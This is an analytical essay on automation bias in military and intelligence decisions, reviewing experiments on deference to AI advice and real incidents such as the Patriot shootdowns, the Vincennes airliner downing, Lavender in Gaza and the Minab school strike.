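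The experiment also tests automation bias incompletely. It measures commission errors but not omission errors, because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Everyone also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, a protection against anchoring that an analyst lacks when opening an image with a box already drawn on it.

### When nobody can check the answer

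In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked civilians to play drone operators in a task where they could not check the machine's advice. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, which had told participants that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that errors could kill children, and never told them whether they or the robot had been right.

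In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and the implied decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, and after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had picked the answers to reverse at random. They were more likely to reverse an answer when it was wrong, so they still had some sense of what they had seen.

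Whether this was too much trust depends on how good the person and the machine are. Suppose that a person is right with probability $p$ and a machine with probability $q$, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the person is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}.$$

These participants were right 72 percent of the time. When someone that accurate disagrees with the machine, the chance that the person is right is 72 percent if the machine's answers are random, 50 percent if the machine is equally accurate, and 22 percent if it is right 90 percent of the time. The person should therefore give way only if the machine is more accurate.

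The robot's advice was random, so participants should have kept their first answers every time, but nobody had told them this. Someone who assumed that the robot was about as accurate as they were had no reason to prefer either answer, and reversing 58 percent of the time is close to choosing at random. Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and judged by its results, it was. It is weaker evidence that people reason badly about machines, because the participants had no way to learn how accurate the robot was. Officers with a newly installed system may be in the same position.

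The robot's manner might account for some of the effect. It had a face, made gestures, and said things like "I don't agree". It made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or projected on a screen, and in a second experiment people trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least humanlike. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred to it more often, which suggests that they believed it was competent and weren't just being polite. The task models a person making a grave decision from a partial memory of something seen briefly. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend it to model how armed forces really identify targets.

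### When the machine's mistakes are visible

The Australian experiments are at the other extreme. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024, following a pilot in 2023. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes the same experiments more briefly, so the two publications are one piece of evidence.

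Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip a stranger approached, carrying a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could shoot or hold fire, and the rules allowed shooting only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software displays, and some of the labels were wrong.

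The first 54 cadets watched clear footage. They decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 percent with no labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they showed another 27 cadets a darker, blurrier version. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect. This time the cadets did best with wrong labels, at 72.2 percent, which is presumably chance. (The longer account presents the breakdown by label as coming from one set of clips, but the figures average out to the overall rates.)

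With samples this small, a finding of "no significant effect" could miss a difference of ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal to the people who might be shot. The 27 cadets made 324 decisions, or about 108 for each kind of label if the clips were evenly divided. With so few decisions, chance could easily create or hide a difference of that size.

The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. The researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong, and wrong labels were about as common as right ones. By the formula above, a label no better than a coin toss should never change anyone's mind. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI once they caught its first mistake. With an AI this unreliable, that was calibrated trust rather than algorithm aversion. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may also trust their own eyes over an AI because they have always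 relied on them, in which case they would ignore good labels too. An experiment with labels that were right nine times in ten could test this.

Better labels might have helped, because the cadets made some bad mistakes. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a stranger in military clothing on clear footage was 93.7 percent when he carried a rifle and 32.1 percent when he carried the camera, which had an unusual shape. The correct decision in the second case was to hold fire, so cadets apparently shot the man with the camera about two times in three. The longer account describes the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

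Cadets' own accounts were a poor measure of how the machine influenced them. On the blurry footage, they said that wrong labels had made their decisions worse in 45.2 percent of cases, but their decisions were no worse. They were also overwhelmingly confident in their choices, including the wrong ones.

### Approving a strike

The largest military sample, 2,015 Israeli personnel, comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments. They report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), contrasts this with "widespread fears of automation bias". According to a reader's summary in the comments there, both experiments compared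 an AI with human analysts, and participants preferred the humans.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 percent of officers approve a strike when a human analyst recommends it and 50 percent approve the same strike when an AI does. If the strike is justified and the AI is as reliable as the analyst, the ten-point gap reflects aversion to AI. If the AI is less reliable, the officers are right to be more cautious with it. If the target is a grain truck, half of the officers have approved a wrongful strike on the AI's advice, which is the error that people fear, and even more have done so on the human analyst's advice.

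The same two percentages are consistent with all of these cases. Approval rates can show that people treat a machine differently from a person, but not that trust in either is misplaced, unless we know which strikes were justified or how accurate each source is. The Israeli result is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a computer merely because it is a computer. It is much weaker evidence of how many bad recommendations they would approve, which is the concern raised by reports that Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds.

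A similar problem affects the finding about explanations. The researchers added "explainable AI" features, which show the user some of the basis for a recommendation. Participants saw three points of source data, according to the reader's summary. Aversion decreased, and according to the abstract, people evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. More thoughtful evaluation would be a gain, but a higher approval rate is one only if the extra approvals go to justified strikes, and an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

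Clive Robinson, another reader of Schneier on Security, argued that an analyst may be able to see the inputs to a recommendation but can't tell whether the system is withholding others. Showing the inputs might therefore reduce commission errors without reducing omission errors. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers would have to include recommendations they know are wrong and see whether explanations raise approval of the good ones more than the bad.

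Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which participants judged hypothetical cases whose features were varied at random to show how much each affected their opinions. Kahn and colleagues cite it, together with an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a conservative view of how to use and oversee it. Such opinions may predict which systems officers will accept. But participants don't receive advice from the hypothetical systems, so the method can't show whether a cautious officer would notice wrong advice.

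### Why the results differ

The headline figures from these experiments differ more than the participants' behaviour did. In the aircraft task, random advice contradicts a participant's first answer half of the time. The 9,000 adults changed 23 percent of their answers after getting advice, so they gave way in at most 46 percent of disagreements, which is not so far from the 58.3 percent in Holbrook's experiment. The cadets changed 14 percent of their answers, or at most 28 percent of disagreements.

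The remaining difference seems to depend mainly on whether people could see the answer for themselves. Comparisons within single experiments support this. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In Holbrook's experiment, people who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who did not. In the Australian experiment, blurring the footage made cadets say they relied on the labels more, but it did not measurably change their choices. This result fits less well, although the cadets knew the labels were unreliable.

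If that is right, the reassuring results from cadets apply to military tasks in which a person can find the answer by looking at a picture. An officer with a long list of fused targets can't do this, and is closer to someone trying to remember which symbol was on the fourth image.

Stakes explain less, though the prospect of killing the wrong people does seem to make people more cautious. The Israeli personnel were most wary of the AI when civilians were at greatest risk, and Holbrook's participants were harder to sway when they had first identified a target as civilian. But Holbrook's participants still gave way in most disagreements, despite the recent reminder about children. All of these stakes were imaginary, and nobody knows how closely a mouse click in a laboratory resembles the real decision.

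These experiments offer little support for the common explanation that time pressure makes people defer to machines. Holbrook's participants deferred the most, although they could think for as long as they liked once the image reappeared. The cadets at West Point had ten seconds or less and deferred much less. The harder aircraft rounds were meant to raise the pressure, but they also hid more of the aircraft, so the effects of pressure and visibility can't be separated. Some of the Australian cadets complained that 20 seconds was too long and that they felt no urgency. None of these teams kept the task the same and changed only the time allowed.

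### What an hour cannot show

The typical West Point cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Where there was a right answer, the machine was wrong about half the time, an error rate that no army would accept in a system it had bought.

Months of using a more accurate system might make people complacent, or might teach them where it fails, as experience apparently taught the operators in the 18th Airborne Corps. A 20-minute session can't show which would happen, because the participants never had that experience.

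*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying prolonged use. For three months, 62 US military cadets on a strategy course worked with an adviser in a realistic command-centre simulation. The adviser, a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21, helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which saving every soldier would kill 4 million civilians and saving every civilian would kill 6 million soldiers. There were also three compromises between these two options.

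The adviser, a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21, first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible. Twenty of the cadets with a robot and ten of those with a human changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

The dilemma has no right answer, and each recommendation drew attention to something a reasonable person might weigh, so people who were swayed in both directions within a few minutes were not necessarily too deferential. No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes in people's answers may have come from simply thinking again. The robot and the human had about equal influence, although 21 people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

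The researchers put the dilemma to the cadets only at the end of the three months, so there is no first-week result to show whether familiarity made the robot more or less persuasive. They were studying the robot's influence on a moral choice, and did not test whether cadets who had spent a term validating targets with an adviser could still do it alone.

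## What do real operations show about deference to machines?

Official inquiries into real operations have sometimes reconstructed, almost to the second, what a machine displayed and what its crew did. The best-documented cases are the American Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and the cruiser *Vincennes*'s destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A Patriot crew acted on an incorrect classification, but the crew of *Vincennes* believed something that their own ship's data contradicted.

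Outsiders know much less about Israel's targeting in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran than about the other two cases. The software used in these campaigns is closer to what analysts now use, but most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials. All four cases drew attention because people died who should not have, so they can't show how often people defer to machines or how often deferring turns out well.

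### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that combines a radar, a computer and interceptor missiles. Its main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the aircraft had just begun its descent when a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. They got no reply, and with about a minute to decide, they fired. The Tornado's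 pilot and navigator died instantly.

The software had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were poor. They were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

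The crew did check before firing, but their check was not independent of the machine's conclusion. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it gave no IFF reply, so the crew learned little from querying it again and getting no reply. The wider air picture would have given them better independent evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes the battery as "autonomous" for this reason, not because a machine was making the decisions.

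The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. It counted three friendly-fire incidents. Besides downing the Tornado, Patriot shot down an American aircraft that it had classified as a ballistic missile, killing one person. In the other incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

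A system can be very accurate by one measure and dangerous by another. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these engagements was a mistake. An operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how often an alarm is right, and the error rate per flight is a poor guide to that.

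Even so, the public figures don't show how far the operators over-trusted Patriot, because the board's published summary does not give the number of false alarms that crews recognised and ignored. If they had ignored a hundred, the two shootdowns would look like rare lapses by usually sceptical crews. The board also says there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements confirmed as successful and the other probably successful. The same readiness to fire quickly may have contributed to that success.

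The Tornado shootdown was clearly a commission error. Whether it was also automation bias depends on how much the crew could have known. They saw no evidence that the track was friendly, the rules of engagement allowed them to fire, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. It was mainly the organisation that trusted the system too much, because it gave its crews broad criteria and taught them to act on the result.

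### What the crew of *Vincennes* believed

On July 3, 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The ship shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing some 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, displayed their movements, and recorded both its own data and what operators did at their consoles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

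The crew decided early on that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, largely because of one reading. The airliner was replying to IFF queries with a Mode III code, which any aircraft can use, but an operator's separate IFF display briefly showed a Mode II code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying the area around the airport instead of following the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Aegis's main system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

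As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer reported that it was descending and speeding up, as it might in an attack. The recordings show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said he "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable.

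A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The inquiry also offered a simpler explanation. The petty officer may have called out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others may have heard it as altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone checking it had to use a small display.

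The crew's memories were no more reliable. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. The crew's beliefs also reached the public through the Pentagon's first account, which described the aircraft as diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the recordings, the crew's version might have remained the accepted one.

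### Did they reject what the machine told them?

*Vincennes* has become a standard example of people wrongly overriding a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one that was climbing. The inquiry supports the claim about the climb, but not the claim about identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. The system displayed a steady climb and a code consistent with a civilian flight, and the crew had to work out what they meant.

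There is also little sign that the crew saw the correct altitude and refused to believe it. Some of them read it correctly at various points. One officer stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the adviser who passed on the false report had not looked at the altitude, which would have corrected his colleague. He neglected the data rather than distrusting it, as he would have in a case of algorithm aversion.

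The crew also relied too much on a machine, because their belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a single reading on the separate IFF display. Telling them to trust machines more, or less, would not have addressed both this mistake and their underuse of the other electronic source. They needed to know that the IFF display could show a signal from a different aircraft than the one they had selected.

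It is uncertain how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis's data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield, was not answering warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. All three had the same recordings, which can't show what the captain would have done with a correct report.

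The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the aircraft's lack of radar emissions. But the aircraft was not heading straight for *Sides*, and he was not in a gunfight. The two captains may therefore have reached different judgements more because of their situations than because of how well either used his equipment.

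### How an organisation shapes reliance

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can build automation bias into the way they work. Both systems can identify tracks, pick out threats and, if the crew permits, fire without further human action. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis, the Navy has several sailors identify a track, even when the system can do it automatically, and warns them that the equipment may be faulty.

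The comparison helps explain why having a person approve each shot may achieve little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. They quote a researcher who says a semi-automatic system becomes in effect fully automatic when its staff are poorly trained. An operator who has a minute to decide, has no independent information and has been told to trust the computer has little basis for refusing.

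The evidence about training is stronger for the Army than for the Navy. The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry both found that the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote the Navy's warning about faulty equipment from a 1991 manual, which dates from three years after *Vincennes* shot down the airliner and so can't show what the ship's crew had learned. The manual also says that if time is short and there is no correct IFF response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors who distrusted their equipment could therefore follow the manual and still fire on a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed, the same mistake the Patriot crew made.

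A staffing change also mattered on *Vincennes*. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and filled that officer's usual post with someone inexperienced. Crist thought this removed a second check on the information reaching the captain. Fogarty's report adds that the petty officer saw the replacement as a weak leader and took on a leading role himself. The captain had made the change to get better advice, and Crist accepted that the captain could not have foreseen its effect.

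Poor design could also account for much of what looks like poor judgement. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that such accidents come from the way armed forces buy and develop software, with too little contact between developers and users. Its cases include *Vincennes* and the 2003 shootdowns. It also describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the system lost precision because operators had left it running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system that long without a restart.

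The two inquiries give this argument some support. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. The Defense Science Board called for changes to Patriot's software and displays as well as its training. A better display might have prevented the error on *Vincennes* without changing anyone's attitude to machines. But the adviser already had the correct altitude in front of him, so design can't fully explain the error.

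### Lavender, the Gospel and the 20 seconds

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Another system, Lavender, deals with people. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after an internal check of a few hundred cases had found it right about 90 percent of the time.

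One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human being except a stamp of approval. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man. That check could catch a woman using a phone that the system had linked to a militant, but it would miss a male civilian whose habits or contacts resembled a militant's. If one in ten of the people marked by the system was not a militant, an officer who reviewed 50 in a day would wrongly approve about five on average, minus the few this check caught.

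The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

A 20-second approval could be reasonable if analysts had already spent hours verifying the target, so the dispute is mainly about what happened before the approval. The military says there was independent verification, while Abraham's sources said nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices. The accounts of six officers with direct experience are substantial evidence that some approvals worked as they described. But the officers were anonymous and gave their timings from memory, and without the approval logs, nobody outside the military can tell how common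 the practice was.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, automation bias may be the wrong name for what they described, because they reportedly knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. By their account, the army had decided to accept those errors in return for more targets. This would be complacency caused by policy rather than by a false belief about the software. It would also be compatible with the wariness that Israeli personnel showed in the targeting experiment, because an officer can distrust a system and still follow orders to use it.

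Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war. It unleashed it in Gaza* (2024), in the Washington Post, described a debate among senior officers about the quality of AI-produced intelligence and whether people examined the AI's recommendations closely enough. Some also worried that the emphasis on technology had weakened the military's intelligence analysis, including the habit of taking warnings directly to commanders. The military replied that the tools had made a human-led process more accurate. Neither side provided measurements of how well analysts worked without the tools, before or after the change.

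### Iran and the school at Minab

The American air and missile campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons for them. This establishes that the system had a large part in the campaign as a whole, but not what part, if any, it had in a particular strike.

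On the first day, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* puts the death toll at at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts it at at least 175. A Just Security legal analysis notes that the school shares a block with buildings used by the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says the school building was once part of the military base, though accounts differ on when it became a school.

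American officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people, some of them familiar with AI's role in the operations, and reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error. The military then opened a formal investigation that would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not formally released any findings more than 120 days after the strike.

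None of these accounts establishes that AI misidentified the school. Military Times reports that former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had given Maven outdated data. It also quotes the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who had no inside knowledge but thought the missile had simply struck the coordinates it was given. According to Amnesty International USA, the head of Anthropic, whose AI models the US military has used, said he did not know whether or how its software had helped select targets in Iran. Amnesty wants the investigation to cover the use of AI.

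If the former officials are right, the software did not make the original mistake, but planners may still have deferred to it. If people entered an old record and Maven displayed it on a modern map among current intelligence, the display may have encouraged a planner to assume, wrongly, that somebody had checked the record recently. It is just as possible that the planners treated the record as they would have treated an entry on a paper list, which can also be years out of date.

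To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need to know whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only stored it, whether it showed the age of the record, and what checks people made before the launch. They would also need to know whether planners had skipped checks they used to make before they had the software. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That could be true whatever the answers are, because the duty to verify a target applies whichever tool stores its coordinates.

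### Nobody measured what they could do before

None of the published accounts of these cases compares people's unaided skill before they had the system with their unaided skill later. An inquiry tries to establish why a particular disaster happened, not whether anyone's skill had declined over the years. The adviser on *Vincennes* had served aboard the ship for five years and was fully qualified for his job. He could presumably read an altitude, but he didn't check it in the last minute or so of the crisis.

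The Patriot cases suggest that some operators may never have acquired a skill they needed. The British inquiry said the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite a criticism that Army air-defence training favoured rote drills over high-level judgement. Operators who had never learned to question a classification could not have lost the ability through disuse. Never-skilling is still only an inference here, because nobody reports testing whether better-trained crews would hold fire when shown the same display.

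In the case of Gaza, the officers worried about an institution, whose ability can decline even if none of its members become less skilled. An intelligence unit that starts hiring engineers instead of linguists may get worse at interpreting Arabic conversations, even if its linguists know Arabic as well as before. The same could happen if experienced analysts left or commanders stopped listening to them.

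## What happens to analysis when a language model does the first draft?

The software in the cases from Gaza and Iran mostly handled names, buildings and coordinates. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write the assessment. An analyst who used to write it from a pile of reports may now start with a complete draft.

In experiments with civilians, people often adopted a chatbot's wrong answers. When a chatbot chose examples to suit their theories, they became more confident but got no closer to the truth. None of the participants were intelligence analysts. Analysts have training that the participants lacked, but their conclusions are also harder to check than the answer to a puzzle.

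### Why an assessment is hard to check

Many assessments are never clearly proved right or wrong. If an analyst warns of an attack and the commander reinforces the border, the enemy may call off the attack, and nobody can then tell whether the warning was right. The enemy may also plant evidence, for instance by parking empty fuel trucks where a satellite will photograph them.

*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, contrasts language models with software that identifies enemy vehicles. Operators can, in principle, check whether the software has identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if it is wrong. The article argues that language models pose a different challenge in intelligence analysis and planning. For example, a photograph cannot settle whether a brigade is "probably" preparing to attack.

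Analysts partly make up for the lack of results by following standards for how they reason. American intelligence agencies expect them to consider rival explanations, describe how good their sources are, and state both how likely a judgement is to be true and how confident they are in it. Likelihood and confidence are different, since an analyst could be completely confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads but have hardly any confidence in an estimate that a coup is 50 percent likely.

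Considering rival explanations means asking how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Suppose an analyst thinks a brigade is equally likely to be preparing an attack or an exercise. Fuel trucks at the railway siding are about equally likely in either case, so they shouldn't change the estimate, however many photographs of them arrive. An intercepted call that is twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise raises the chance of an attack from 50 to 67 percent. The analyst then notices that the brigade's field hospital has not moved. If that is four times as likely before an exercise, the chance of an attack falls to 33 percent.

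Writing is part of analysis, because an analyst who writes "therefore" has to decide whether the conclusion follows. Someone editing a finished draft can skip that decision. *Sooner or Later, Someone Is Going to Need to Think* (2026), a blog post by a teacher of senior military officers, describes a fictional analyst who has edited AI drafts for eighteen months. When she has to work without her laptop and explain her reasoning to a general, she can't. Only tests that take the AI away can show whether real analysts end up like her. The post also points out that even when the AI is available, deciding whether a draft has left something out or framed a question badly requires a view that did not come from the draft.

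### Adopting the chatbot's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people reason when they have a chatbot to consult. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people seven puzzles each, all with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The experiments used reworded puzzles, and hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of them and confidently argue for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

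In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People who could consult one got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8 percent of the time.

That last figure overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because many people would have given the same wrong answers by themselves. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants followed it on about 42, but they got only about 14 fewer right than the group without a chatbot. In most of those 42 cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

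Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They count every wrong answer taken from the chatbot as surrender, whether the participant copied it or worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Each case is a commission error, but the experiments can't show how much thought went into it. Any participant who had seen chatbots solve such puzzles before also had some reason to trust this one.

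Overall, people with the chatbot were accurate about 51 percent of the time, slightly more than people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Their confidence rose from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, about twice as much as their accuracy. A tool with the same effect on analysts could make their assessments a little more accurate and still mislead readers who rely on the stated confidence.

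In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were after each puzzle. People were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right. They apparently did not know when it was wrong, contrary to Defense One's report that they relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

The second experiment kept the task the same and changed only the time allowed, a comparison missing from the military experiments. Of 485 participants, about half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. Those with the limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for the others, so there is little sign that time pressure made people defer more. But in the pooled data from all three experiments, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were much less likely than others to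 find the right one.

This experiment also gives the best evidence here in favour of the AI. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 percent right when its answers were correct, compared with 34.0 percent for people who used it once or never. When its answers were wrong, those who used it at least twice got 12.1 percent right. People chose how much to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A staff with an hour to brief its commander could gain a great deal from an accurate model.

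In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants were better at judging when to trust the chatbot. They rejected its wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often.

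But the money and feedback also improved people's own reasoning, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent right without the chatbot, so there were more puzzles on which a wrong answer from the chatbot could mislead them. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with about 12 points for people without incentives. Averaged over its right and wrong answers, the chatbot raised the accuracy of people without incentives from about 42 to 50 percent but did not help those with them. These baselines are rough because each participant attempted only one puzzle unaided. Analysts presumably care about being right, so an unreliable model may help them less than it helped the participants without incentives.

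Analysts don't get the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave gave participants along with money. Because the experiment combined the two, it can't show whether caring about the answer would be enough on its own.

### What office workers say about their own thinking

Writers on this subject usually cite a survey as evidence from real work, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). It collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, had done with generative AI. All of them used AI at least once a week, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). Those who were more confident in the AI tended to report less critical thinking about its output, while those who were more confident in their own skills tended to report more.

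The pattern resembles the one in the puzzle experiments, where people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But the survey can't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email may both be confident in it and think little about the result because the task is easy. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of how hard they thought, and the Australian cadets showed how inaccurate such accounts can be.

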